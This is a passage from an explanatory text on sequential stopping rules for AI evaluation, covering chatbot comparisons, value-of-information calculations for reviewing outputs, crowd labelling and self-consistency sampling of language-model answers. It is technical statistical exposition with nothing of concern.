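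Checking after every judgment requires a wider interval. After 100 judgments that split almost evenly, an ordinary interval extends about 10 percentage points on either side of the estimate. A standard confidence sequence, tuned to be narrow at around that number of judgments, extends about 15, and would need roughly 240 judgments in total to narrow to 10. A company that knows it will look only once is therefore better off using the ordinary interval.

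#### Ranking AI models

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used two gamblers for each pair of AI models, one betting on each model, and stopped the comparison when either gambler reached the limit. A sorting algorithm then chose the next pair. On stored judgments of 46 models from LMArena, a website where people vote on anonymous answers, the method used 9.7% of the judgments. Its ranking agreed with 61.0% of the preferences in the data, compared with 62.6% for a ranking based on all the judgments.

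The method did less well where data were scarce, identifying the correct winner in only about 86% of comparisons in a dataset with fewer than 100 judgments per pair. The 5% guarantee limits false results among tests that reach the threshold, but it doesn't ensure that a test will reach the threshold before the judgments run out.

Khosravi and Huo extended the approach to models that all answer the same questions. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, they needed only 6.2% of a full evaluation to determine whether each of 395 models belonged in the top three. Most of the models were easy to rule out because they were far from the top three. For the twenty best models alone, the same task took 31%. Halfway through the evaluation, the method had established half of the pairwise orderings among those twenty on MMLU, but none on ARC-Challenge, a science test. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026),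 a survey of ways to shorten AI evaluations, warns that telling apart models with similar scores may require almost the full test.

### What can still go wrong

A sequential test that assumes judgments are independent stops too soon if they are not. Suppose two AI judges always give the same verdict and the chatbot company enters both verdicts into its SPRT. Every piece of evidence counts twice, so the test reaches its limits with half the evidence it needs. The chance of wrongly concluding that the win rate is 70% rises from about 5% to more than 15%. Judges who discuss a case create a similar problem.

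Statisticians can correct for dependence if they know its structure. *Robust Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Generalized Estimating Equations* (2026) estimates how strongly observations from the same person or group resemble one another, then sets thresholds by simulation. Khosravi and Huo's method allows any dependence between different models' scores on the same question, but the evaluator must present the questions in random order.

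The SPRT can also mislead when neither hypothesis is true. If the new chatbot's real win rate is 60%, wins and losses almost cancel out in the log-likelihood ratio. The test then takes more than 50 judgments on average and chooses between 50% and 70% almost at random. A company that would be happy with a 60% win rate should make 60% the alternative hypothesis, although the test will then need far more judgments.

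Estimates also tend to be too extreme when a test stops. A chatbot that wins its first nine comparisons has an observed win rate of 100%, even if its true rate is 70%. In the company's SPRT, every test that ends in the new chatbot's favour within 37 judgments gives an estimate above 70%. In the rose trial, the solution had won 91% of comparisons when the 5% plan stopped, but only 78% after 23 pairs. This bias affects many studies, since early stopping is common. *From aggressive to conservative early stopping in Bayesian group sequential designs* (2026) cites a review in which about 68% of published group sequential trials stopped early. A confidence sequence still gives a valid range, but its midpoint can be biased. A company that needs an accurate win rate, and not just a winner, can collect a fixed number of new judgments after the test and estimate the rate from those alone.

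None of these methods detects a systematic error, such as a preference for longer answers that all the judges share. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026) point out a similar limit in *CITE* for repeated answers from one model. Their test can certify that an answer is the model's most common one, but not that it is correct.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, correct biased AI judges by comparing them with people. AI models judge every item, and humans check a random selection, with more checks where human answers are harder to predict. Each human answer is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, so checking difficult items more often doesn't distort the average. This gives a confidence sequence for the average human judgment that stays valid however biased the AI judges are, though it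 can't correct a bias that the humans share. On data from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), the method needed about 870 human judgments to produce a range 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative.

### Does the stopping rule matter at all?

Many Bayesian statisticians do not think repeated looks require a correction. Suppose a company's chatbot wins nine comparisons and loses three. If the company planned exactly twelve comparisons, the one-sided p-value is 0.073. If it planned to stop at the third loss, the p-value is 0.033. Only the second result is significant at the 5% level, although the judgments are identical. To a Bayesian, it is absurd that the company's private intentions should change what can be concluded from them.

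Bayesians start with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible win rates, and update it using the likelihood of the data. If *p* is the win rate, the likelihood of nine wins and three losses is proportional to *p*⁹(1 − *p*)³ under both plans, so the updated probabilities, called the posterior, are the same. If every win rate was equally probable at the start, the probability that the new chatbot wins more than half the time is 95.4%.

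Frequentists, who judge a method by how often it errs in repeated use, reply that such a rule can be exploited. Suppose the chatbots are equally good, and a researcher with the same prior checks after every judgment and stops once there is a 97.5% probability that one of them is better. She will stop within 100 judgments more than 22.7% of the time, the rate in Armitage, McPherson and Rowe's table, because her condition is slightly easier to meet than their significance test. If she continues long enough, she is practically certain to meet it.

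A Bayesian would answer that her prior was wrong for this case. By treating all win rates as equally probable, she gave essentially no probability to a rate of exactly 50%. If the chatbots might be equally good, the prior should include that possibility. For instance, suppose the company gives equal probability to win rates of 50% and 70%. The posterior probability of 70% then reaches 95% when the likelihood ratio reaches 19. That is also the SPRT's upper limit, so in this example the Bayesian and the frequentist stop at the same judgment.

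Bayesians and frequentists still disagree about what the 95% means. If the prior is right, conclusions to which a Bayesian assigns 95% probability will be correct 95% of the time on average, whatever the stopping rule. A frequentist wants a limit on the error rate for every possible win rate, including those that are improbable under the prior. The Bayesian approach is reasonable for a company that makes its own decision and trusts its prior. But a company that publishes a leaderboard has to persuade readers with different priors, some of whom suspect that it stopped collecting judgments when the results suited it, so it has good reason to use a method whose error rate does not depend on anyone's prior.

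## When is another judgment worth its cost?

An SPRT with 5% error rates requires the same strength of evidence about a spelling mistake as about dangerous medical advice. A cost-benefit rule accounts for the stakes by having the organisers continue as long as they expect further judgments to reduce their losses by more than the judgments cost.

Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, analysed this choice in general terms. At each stage, the decision-maker either acts or pays for another observation, and wrong actions have a cost too. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer popularised a way to put a price on the next observation in the 1960s. The expected value of sample information is

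(expected loss of the best decision now) − (average expected loss of the best decision after seeing the new judgments).

Nobody knows in advance what the new judgments will be, so the second term averages over every possible result, weighted by its probability.

### What one review is worth

Suppose an AI company has to decide whether to release an output that may be harmful. It assigns a loss of 10 units to releasing a harmful output and 1 unit to withholding a harmless one. Each reviewer works independently and is right 80% of the time, whether the output is harmful or not.

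If *p* is the probability of harm, releasing the output has an expected loss of 10*p* and withholding it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 1/11, or about 9%, so the company should release the output only if *p* is lower. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 1991) gives the general rule that a precaution is worth taking if the probability that it is needed exceeds C/(C + B), where C is the cost of taking it unnecessarily and B is the benefit of taking it when it is needed.

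Suppose 20% of similar outputs have turned out to be harmful. Without a review, the company should withhold the output, at an expected loss of 0.80. One review could lead to two results:

| Verdict | How often | Probability of harm afterwards | Best decision | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 32% | 50% | Withhold | 0.50 |
| Harmless | 68% | 5.9% | Release | 0.59 |

With the review, the expected loss is 0.32 × 0.50 + 0.68 × 0.59 = 0.56. This is 0.24 lower than without it, so the company should pay up to 0.24 for the review. The review is valuable only because it might return a "harmless" verdict, since the company would otherwise withhold the output. According to a theorem in the lecture notes *Sequential Decisions*, a free judgment is always worth waiting for if it might change the decision, but a judgment that can't change the decision is worth nothing, however informative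 it is.

### One review can be worthless when two are valuable

Now suppose the probability of harm is 40%. The company should still withhold the output, at an expected loss of 0.60. A single review has no value here because it can't change that decision. Even if the reviewer calls the output harmless, the probability of harm falls only to 14%, which is above the 9% limit.

Two reviews can change the decision. If both reviewers call the output harmless, which happens 40% of the time, the probability of harm falls to 4% and the company can release it. Getting both reviews lowers the expected loss from 0.60 to about 0.38, so the pair is worth about 0.22.

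A company that looks only one step ahead may stop too early, because it calculates that the next review is worth nothing. Heckerman and colleagues point out that such one-step analysis is also inconsistent, since it assumes at every step that the next observation will be the last, then repeats the calculation and may call for another.

Information doesn't always have diminishing returns, so buying the most valuable judgment at each step may not work well. The first judgment can be worth less than a later one because it may take several to justify a different action. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove that this can happen even in simple models with independent evidence. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, argues that returns do diminish if one measures the quantity of information in another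 way, but that doesn't help a company that has to buy whole reviews.

### Planning backwards

The solution is backward induction, which works out the best decision at the last stage first, then moves back one stage at a time. Suppose each review costs 0.10, the probability of harm is 40%, and the company can afford at most two reviews.

If the first reviewer says "harmless", the probability of harm is 14%. Stopping means withholding the output, at an expected loss of 0.86. A second review would reduce the expected loss to 0.46, or 0.56 including the fee, so the company should buy it. If the first reviewer says "harmful", the probability of harm is 73% and one more verdict can't change the decision, so the company should stop and withhold the output, at an expected loss of 0.27.

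The first review leads to a loss of 0.56 with a probability of 56% and 0.27 with a probability of 44%, which averages 0.43. Adding the fee gives 0.53. This is less than the 0.60 that the company would lose by stopping immediately, so it should buy the first review even though that review is worthless on its own.

Buying the reviews one at a time also saves money, because the company needs the second only if the first reviewer answers "harmless". The two-review plan is worth its cost at any fee below 0.14, compared with 0.11 if the company has to hire both reviewers at once.

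Without the limit of two reviews, the best plan at a fee of 0.10 is to release the output once "harmless" verdicts outnumber "harmful" ones by three, and to withhold it as soon as "harmful" verdicts are one ahead. This takes 2.6 reviews on average and lowers the total expected loss, fees included, to 0.46. Like the SPRT, the plan has two limits, but their positions depend on the fee and the losses from mistakes. Releasing requires much stronger evidence than withholding because the loss from a mistaken release is ten times as large. Blackwell and colleagues gave explicit solutions for problems with two actions and a fixed price per observation.

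#### When there are too many possibilities

Full planning quickly becomes impractical when the judgments are more varied. Ten votes among six categories can arrive in about 60 million sequences. Kamar and Horvitz (2013), in *Light at the End of the Tunnel*, dealt with this problem in data from Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers sorted galaxies into six classes. Each galaxy had 44 votes on average. A statistical model could predict the final classification with 88% accuracy from the image alone, and 98% once it had many votes.

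No single vote was informative enough to change the model's prediction, so a rule that looked only one vote ahead performed exactly like one that collected no votes. Kamar and Horvitz instead simulated complete sequences of the remaining votes to estimate the value of continuing. With a reward of $1 for a correct classification and a cost of a hundredth of a cent per vote, their method was as accurate as collecting every vote but used 54% of them.

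Heckerman and colleagues proposed a simpler shortcut. If no single test is worth its cost, the decision-maker ranks the tests by their individual net value and checks whether the best two together are worth their cost, then the best three, and so on. Looking only one step ahead isn't always harmful. They cite a study by Gorry in which it barely reduced the accuracy of a program that diagnosed congenital heart disease. Looking only one step ahead does the most harm when each judgment is weak and the current decision is hard to overturn.

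### Higher stakes, different evidence

The costs determine how sure the company needs to be. The table returns to the output with a 20% probability of harm and changes only the cost of releasing a harmful one:

| Cost of a harmful release | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release if the probability of harm is below | 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Unanimous "harmless" verdicts needed | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
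| Value of a single review | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |

A single review is worth nothing when it can't change the company's decision about releasing an output. This happens at low stakes, where the company can release the output whatever the reviewer thinks, and at high stakes, where one favourable verdict isn't enough. A universal rule such as "stop at 95% confidence" would require too much evidence in some of these cases and too little in others.

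*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in AI agents that could question a person before acting. One agent asked another question only if its estimated value exceeded its cost, while another stopped at 90% confidence. A correct answer was worth 1 in an animal-guessing game and 10 in a medical diagnosis, and in the example the paper describes, each question cost 0.05. In the animal game, the value-based agent stopped after eight questions with the right answer at only 55% confidence, while the confidence-based agent needed 17 questions to reach it. In the medical case, the confidence-based agent stopped after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis, while the value-based agent continued to the thirteenth and got it right.

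Across all tests, the value-based agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worse when questions were expensive. At a cost of 0.20 per question, one version scored −0.96 in the guessing tasks, although it could have scored 0 by asking nothing. A cost-benefit rule depends on accurate estimates of each question's value. The agent had to make these estimates from its own beliefs, which were less well calibrated for medical diagnosis than for animals.

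The same reasoning applies to checking work that a machine has already done. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) considers software that reads figures from documents. If the software is right with probability *q*, an error costs *L*, a human check costs *c* and the human leaves an error with probability *r*, a check pays when

*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*.

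Suppose a check costs $1 and leaves a 2% chance of error. If a mistake would cost $1,000, the company should check any figure it is less than 97.9% confident in. For a $10 mistake the threshold is 88%, and for a $1 mistake checking is never worth the cost.

AI reviewers can roughly follow this logic when they are told how much time is at stake. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed drafts that might contain one wrong figure, with instructions that gave the error rate and the time that checks and missed errors would take. Nearly every review checked either everything or nothing, and the model switched between the two close to the break-even point. At a 5% error rate, where a full check took 27 minutes and skipping it led to an expected loss of 30 minutes, 54% of reviews checked every line. The model used partial checks less than it should have, but this wasted little time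 in that task.

### Paying for a better judge

The next judgment can come from a different kind of judge. Suppose the company, facing a 40% probability of harm, can also consult an expert who is right 95% of the time. The expert's verdict is worth 0.37, while four ordinary reviewers hired together are worth 0.38, but only if their errors are independent. The expert is therefore a good choice at three times the ordinary reviewer's fee, but not at six times.

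An expensive reviewer can also lower accuracy. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) accounts for the reviewer's errors in a case study of environmental AI. Passing the selected cases to a reviewer improved overall accuracy only if the reviewer was correct at least about 93% of the time.

*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines cheap AI judgments with expensive human ones to test which of two values is the true share of items with some property, such as the share of programs that work correctly. The method extends the SPRT by also choosing the source of the next judgment. The source can be the AI, a human judging the item directly, or a human checking the item after seeing the AI's verdict. The last option is most useful when the AI's verdict leaves a lot of doubt.

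In numerical experiments, the method used almost only humans when human review was cheap and almost only AI when it was very expensive. Compared with the cheaper of using only humans or only AI, it saved the most between these extremes, up to 36% as the human fee varied and up to 39% as the error limits became stricter. The experiments assumed that human verdicts are always correct, so these results don't include the cost of human mistakes.

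### Errors that are hard to price

The release example depends on a harmful release costing 10, and in practice nobody may know the real cost. Suppose most harmful releases cost 10, but a few cause a disaster that costs 100,000. The average cost rises to about 11 if one harmful release in 100,000 causes a disaster, and to about 110 if one in 1,000 does. Starting from a 20% probability of harm, the company needs one favourable verdict in the first case and three in the second. It would be slow to learn from experience which case it is in, because even at the higher rate there is a 74% chance that 300 harmful releases would pass without a disaster.

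*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that rare, severe events could come to make up most of the expected losses from AI agents, which would make insurance hard to price. Even a correct average can be a poor guide for an organisation that would not survive the worst case. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, therefore requires a separate assessment of severe but plausible scenarios, without assigning them a probability. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) compares the problem to nuclear safety, where regulators require several layers of protection and do not judge a plant by its expected outcome.

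Setting a fixed limit on errors avoids having to quantify the harm they cause. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (Huang, 2026) explains that this is common in medical screening, because the anxiety and pain caused by a wrong result are hard to quantify. Doctors might require a test to detect 95% of cancers and then choose the version with the fewest false alarms. Whether a test meets the limit still needs careful checking, because in Huang's simulations, tests tuned to detect exactly 95% of cases in one set of data detected fewer than 95% on average in new data.

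A limit also implies how bad one error is compared with another, even if nobody states it. A company that releases outputs only when the probability of harm is below 1% is acting as if a harmful release were 99 times as bad as a mistaken refusal. If it applies the same limit to spelling mistakes and medical advice, it is treating errors in both as equally serious. Pilditch's precision-based rule for AI evaluations implies a similar judgment. If a model succeeds on less than 1% of attempts, the rule treats the interval around the estimate as five times as wide as it is, so testing continues for longer. This is a sensible precaution, but the factor of five is a default setting, not an estimate of how bad it would be to miss a dangerous ability.

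Organisers can use both approaches by setting a limit on the error they fear most and minimising costs within it. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a choice among AI judges that differ in price, speed and accuracy. Its method asks one judge at a time and stops when the probability of a wrong decision falls below a fixed limit. When the limit is strict, two judges are nearly enough, a different one for confirming each possible answer, and the method switches between them according to which answer currently seems more likely. When each verdict is only weak evidence, fixing the number of questions for each judge in advance can cost four times as much as this method.

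The AI company could similarly set a maximum probability of harm for any output it releases, then use the reviewers' fees and the cost of mistaken refusals to decide when to stop seeking reviews and withhold an output. It would still have to justify the maximum, but it would not need to know exactly what a disaster would cost.

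## How many independent answers does one question need?

Companies that pay people to label photographs or web pages often buy the same number of labels for every item. This wastes money on easy items and leaves too little for hard ones. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from judging search results. One or two workers are enough to confirm that facebook.com is a good result for "facebook", but judging solarstorms.org for "solar storms" takes more, because workers may not know the subject.

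Developers who ask an AI model the same question several times and take the most common answer also have to choose how many answers to collect. A stopping rule lets them vary that number from question to question.

### When another label helps

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give a formula for how often a majority vote is right if workers make mistakes independently and are all equally accurate. It produces these figures:

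| Accuracy of each worker | 3 labels | 5 labels | 11 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |

Labels after the third add little accuracy when workers are very accurate. If workers are right 60% of the time, a majority vote of even eleven labels gets a quarter of the items wrong. If most workers get an item wrong, perhaps because a photograph is misleading, extra labels make the majority less likely to be right.

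A company that uses the labels to train a model can spend its money on more labels for the same items or on labelling new ones. Sheng and colleagues simulated this choice with data on mushrooms. When they started with 100 mushrooms and workers who were 60% accurate, adding labels to the same mushrooms improved the model faster than labelling new ones. With 50 mushrooms and 80% accuracy, labelling new mushrooms worked better.

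Buying more labels for the items with the most mixed votes works badly, because a mixed vote can leave less doubt about the answer than a unanimous one. Suppose each worker is right 60% of the time and both answers are equally likely beforehand. After 600 votes for "yes" and 400 for "no", the answer is almost certainly "yes", but after three votes for "yes" and none for "no", there is still a 23% chance that the answer is "no". In the simulations, a rule that favoured mixed votes used most of its labels on a few items and never collected more for items where the votes were unanimous but wrong.

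Sheng and colleagues estimated the probability that an item's current majority is wrong. They began by treating every possible share of "yes" votes as equally likely, updated these probabilities with the votes, and bought more labels for the most uncertain items. Across 12 datasets with simulated workers who were right 60% of the time, models trained on these labels averaged 76.4% accuracy, compared with 73.7% when all items received labels in turn. Accuracy rose to 79.5% when the choice of items also took the trained model's uncertainty into account.

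### Stopping when one answer is far enough ahead

Abraham and colleagues studied 250,000 answers to 2,700 questions on Microsoft's internal labelling platform. The questions varied widely in difficulty, with no typical level for which the company could have chosen one suitable number of workers. The researchers proposed to stop when the leading answer's margin over the second, in votes, reaches

*C*√*t* − ε*t*,

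where *t* is the number of answers so far, and *C* and ε are constants that the company chooses in advance.

The square root accounts for chance. Even if workers are evenly split, one answer will be ahead by roughly √*t* votes after *t* answers, so a small lead is weak evidence of a real preference. If workers do favour one answer, its lead grows in proportion to *t*. With *C* = 2 and ε = 0, an answer that 90% of workers choose typically reaches the required lead after about 6 votes, and one that 55% choose after about 400. As in the chatbot comparisons, halving the gap between the two shares quadruples the number of votes needed.

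The second constant limits spending on contested questions. With ε = 0.2, the typical numbers of answers fall to 4 and 44. The required lead rises to five votes, then shrinks to zero at 100 answers, so the rule always stops by then. This causes more mistakes on contested questions but frees money for the rest. In simulations, values of ε between 0.2 and 0.3 gave the best balance of cost and accuracy. On a public set of 800 language questions with ten labels each, the rule used about six labels per question and had roughly the same error rate (11%) as using all ten.

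The company can save more if it knows which workers are reliable. In Microsoft's data, the worst group of workers made errors 4 percentage points more often than the best group on the easiest ninth of the questions, and 50 points more often on the hardest ninth. Abraham and colleagues therefore gave all workers equal weight at first and shifted weight towards the better ones as voting continued, because a long vote suggests a hard question. In simulations, this worked better than fixed weights.

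### Asking one AI model many times

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question differently each time. In a method called self-consistency, developers draw a fixed number of answers, often 40, and take the most common one. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) added a stopping rule called Adaptive-Consistency. After each answer, the rule compares the counts of the two most common answers and stops if the leader is at least 95% likely to really be the more common one. The usual cap is 40 answers. The calculation is nearly the same as in Sheng and colleagues' rule for human labels.

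With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rule stopped after an average of 10 answers instead of 40, and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 76.2%. With Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, it stopped after an average of 21.7 answers, and accuracy was practically unchanged at 54.1%. Both models are long out of date, but researchers still compare new stopping rules with this one.

#### Why four identical answers can mislead

Suppose a model gives only two answers to a question, A and B, and *p* is the probability that it gives A. The rule starts by treating all values of *p* as equally likely. After *n* answers of A and none of B, the probability that A is the more common answer is

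1 − (1/2)^(*n* + 1).

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and collection stops once the probability that most raters would choose A reaches 95%. Starting from a uniform prior, that probability is 93.8% after three votes for A and 96.9% after four, so the rule stops after four identical answers. If B has appeared once, it requires six votes for A, and if B has appeared twice, it requires eight.

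A model that is evenly split between A and B gives four identical answers one time in eight (2 × (1/2)⁴). If the first four answers are not all the same, the rule checks again after each new answer. By the cap of 40 answers, the rule will have declared a leader about 42% of the time, although neither answer is more common. Checking a significance test repeatedly as data come in causes the same problem.

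As with other Bayesian rules, the 95% certainty still holds on average if the prior is right. The flaw also does little harm to accuracy, because when a model is evenly split between a right and a wrong answer, the winner after 40 votes is no more likely to be right than the winner after four. But it matters if a developer reports the result as 95% certain.

A rule that limits this error to 5% for every possible split needs at least six identical answers before it can stop, as does a two-sided significance test. The anytime-valid rule in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) can't stop before the 53rd answer, even if all of them agree. The paper's experiments used a looser rule that could stop after nine, but its guarantee doesn't account for repeated checks.

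### Rules that allow for repeated checks

Lee and colleagues criticised Adaptive-Consistency for peeking and replaced its calculation with an SPRT. Their method, CONSOL, uses only the votes for the two most common answers and tests whether the leader's share of them is 50% or 50.01%. These hypotheses are so close that each vote is very weak evidence. With the usual 5% limits on both error rates, the test would need about 14,700 identical answers to declare a winner.

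The researchers avoided this by accepting a very high chance of missing a real leader, close to one minus the false positive rate. This brings Wald's upper limit close to zero, so a few votes are enough. They justified the choice by observing that an answer with less than half the votes is seldom correct, so giving up on it loses little. The table compares the results with those from a fixed 40 answers. Tokens are the small pieces of text a model generates, and developers usually pay by the token.

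| Questions and model | Accuracy, 40 answers | Accuracy, Adaptive-Consistency | Accuracy, CONSOL | Tokens saved, Adaptive-Consistency | Tokens saved, CONSOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths, o3-mini (low effort) | 70.0% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 48% | 64% |
| Competition maths, o3-mini (high effort) | 96.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 65% | 85% |
| Advanced science, o3-mini (low effort) | 68.2% | 67.2% | 66.7% | 70% | 86% |
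| School maths, GPT-4o mini | 94.2% | 94.2% | 93.5% | 83% | 89% |

The competition has only 30 problems, so the rise from 70% to 80% amounts to three problems and may be luck. CONSOL saved more than Adaptive-Consistency in every case, but was slightly less accurate on the science and school questions. Its error guarantee is weaker than it looks because it tests whichever answer is ahead. When a model is evenly split between two answers, either one could pull ahead by chance and be wrongly declared the leader.

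*Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) solves this problem with a rule called the Martingale Majority Certificate. Before each new answer arrives, the rule records which answer is currently ahead, so that no answer is used both to choose the leader and to test it. The rule then runs two anytime-valid tests. The first tests the hypothesis that the leader is no more common than the runner-up, and the second that it is no more common than all the remaining answers combined. Sampling stops when the rule can reject both hypotheses. The chance of returning anything other than the model's most common answer is then at most a chosen limit, such as 5%.

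The second test saves the developer from comparing the leader with every other answer separately, but it can be too strict. Suppose a model gives one answer 30% of the time and 70 other answers 1% of the time each. The leader is far more common than any other answer, but it is unlikely ever to pass the test because the other answers together make up 70% of the total.

*CITE*, the method of Ota and colleagues, can handle such a case. The developer names one answer in advance, and the method tests the hypothesis that some other answer is at least as common. It stops when two conditions hold. First, a gambler who bets on the named answer against its closest rival must turn $1 into $60. A simple test requires only $20, but this method divides the 5% error limit among three possible mistakes. Second, the lowest plausible share for the named answer must exceed the highest plausible share for any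 answer that has not yet appeared. After 20 answers, an unseen answer could still have a share of about 24%, and after 100 answers about 7%. The expected number of samples does not depend on how many different answers the model can give.

The developer has to choose the named answer without using the votes that will test it, for instance from a few preliminary answers. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) removes this requirement by running a separate test for every answer that appears and stopping when the first one passes. To pass, an answer must be one the model gives more than half the time, which is stricter than being the most common answer. The method can also use another model's quality scores to decide how much to bet, and bad scores delay the result without invalidating it. In experiments, the method was more accurate than CITE and used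 fewer tokens on average.

#### Refusing to answer

A contested question can use up the whole budget without producing a clear leader. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows sampling to stop without an answer if the remaining budget looks too small. One version guarantees that the chance of returning anything but the model's most common answer is at most the sum of the limits the user sets on two kinds of error.

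That version needs far more than the 16 answers per question that the researchers had collected, so they tested a version without the guarantee. On school maths problems, it used 22.3% fewer answers than collecting eight for every question, but left 18.8% of the questions unanswered. On a harder set, it left about half unanswered, and 82.5% of the answers it gave were correct. Much of the accuracy comes from leaving out difficult questions, so these figures are hard to compare with those of rules that always answer.

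### Getting more from each answer

A developer who has asked a model many similar questions knows roughly how its answers tend to split. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026) uses this history as the prior. The prior describes the usual share of the most common answer, the second most common, and so on, without indicating which answer is which. The paper's rule stops asking when the probability that the current leader is the model's most common answer reaches a target such as 95%.

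If there are only two answers and the split is known, the rule reduces to a required lead. With *p* as the larger share and a target of 95%, the lead is ln 19 / ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), rounded up:

| Split | Lead required | Average number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90–10 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 70–30 | 4 | 9 |
| 60–40 | 8 | 37 |
| 55–45 | 15 | 136 |

With more than two answers, the exact calculation quickly becomes impractical. Counting only the most common answer, the second most common and all the others together is provably enough. As the required confidence approaches 100%, this method needs essentially no more samples than the exact calculation. In the paper's experiments, the rule was about as accurate as earlier rules but needed fewer samples.

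The guarantee depends on how well past questions predict the split on a new one. If the developer expects a 90–10 split but the model's answers are actually split 55–45, the rule still stops at a lead of two, and it picks the less common answer 40% of the time. This could happen when a new question is much harder than the old ones, which is when a developer most needs a reliable warning.

*Adaptive Self-Consistency* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ASC-D, a method that gets more information from each answer than ordinary voting does. When a model finishes its reasoning on a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option and then draws one. In one recorded case, the probabilities for options A to D were 26%, 43%, 21% and 10%. Ordinary voting records only the letter drawn, but ASC-D uses all four probabilities. It tests whether the leading option's average probability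 is higher than each rival's, and limits the chance of returning an option other than the model's most probable one, no matter when sampling stops.

Using the probabilities saves more answers when they vary less from one attempt to the next. Suppose the probabilities of four options average 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the developer accepts a 5% chance of error. By the researchers' formulas, which are exact only for very small error rates, a rule that counts votes needs about 420 answers. A rule that uses the probabilities would need about 31 if every attempt produced the same four. If every attempt ended nearly certain of one option, the probabilities would add almost nothing to the votes.

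On a large set of exam questions, ASC-D needed 46% to 96% fewer attempts than rules that use only the final answers. The reduction was largest where the top two options were closest. With a cap of 128 attempts, ASC-D also certified the correct favourite more often than the other rules on all three models. But it requires access to the model's probabilities and a complete list of possible answers, so it suits multiple-choice questions better than open ones.

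### The most common answer can be wrong

All of these guarantees concern the model's most common answer. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time, a majority of 11 answers is right 25% of the time and a majority of 101 only 2% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the vote settles on the model's most common answer exponentially fast, whether that answer is right or wrong. When it is wrong, a stricter stopping rule would therefore make a wrong result more likely. Aggarwal and colleagues likewise expected their rule to fail wherever a vote with a fixed number of answers fails.

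Further training can also make the mistake harder to notice. Some developers train a model on its own majority answers as though these were known to be correct. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan show that this makes the most common answer even more common, so a stopping rule can certify it with fewer samples, even if it is wrong.

Consistency is still useful evidence, because models tend to be more consistent on questions they can answer. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan found that clear leads were more common on easy maths problems than on hard ones. But the strength of this evidence depends on the model and the questions. In Liu and colleagues' test on harder maths problems, more than one in six of the answers that passed the rule were wrong. A developer can learn this error rate only by trying the rule on questions with known answers.

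A certificate for one question also gives little information about the model's answers to others. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on competition maths problems. Its leading answer averaged only about 42% of its responses to a problem, but an anytime-valid rule still certified a majority on 24% of the problems. Those certificates may all be valid for their own problems, but they don't show that the model usually has a majority answer. To test that, the researchers treat each problem as a single observation. If a developer can collect only a fixed number of answers, it is best to collect one answer to each of as many different problems as possible.

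Agreement is better evidence of correctness when the answers come from different methods. Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, had models solve problems both by reasoning in words and by writing a program. Reasoning in words often led to arithmetic errors, while the programs sometimes used the wrong formula, so the two methods seldom made the same mistake. The researchers stopped collecting answers as soon as the methods agreed. Two answers were enough for 78.6% of the problems. The total number of answers fell by a factor of 9.3, and accuracy was higher than with earlier rules.

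The study also reports that when the two methods agreed, the answer was "safe" at least 99% of the time. An answer counts as safe if it is correct or if the full set of samples would also have produced a wrong answer, so every answer to a problem that the model always gets wrong is safe. This figure is good evidence that stopping early rarely loses a correct answer, but the share of correct answers could be much lower.

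## What if the judges share the same errors?

Agreement between two judges is strong evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each judge is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If they err independently, they agree on 68% of the questions, and 94% of their shared verdicts are right. If they always err on the same questions, they agree every time, but only 80% of their shared verdicts are right, the same as for one judge alone. The table adds two cases in between. The correlation *r* is 0 if the judges' errors are independent and 1 if they are identical.

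| Correlation of errors (*r*) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the judges agree | 68% | 78% | 87% | 100% |
| Shared verdicts that are right | 94% | 89% | 84% | 80% |

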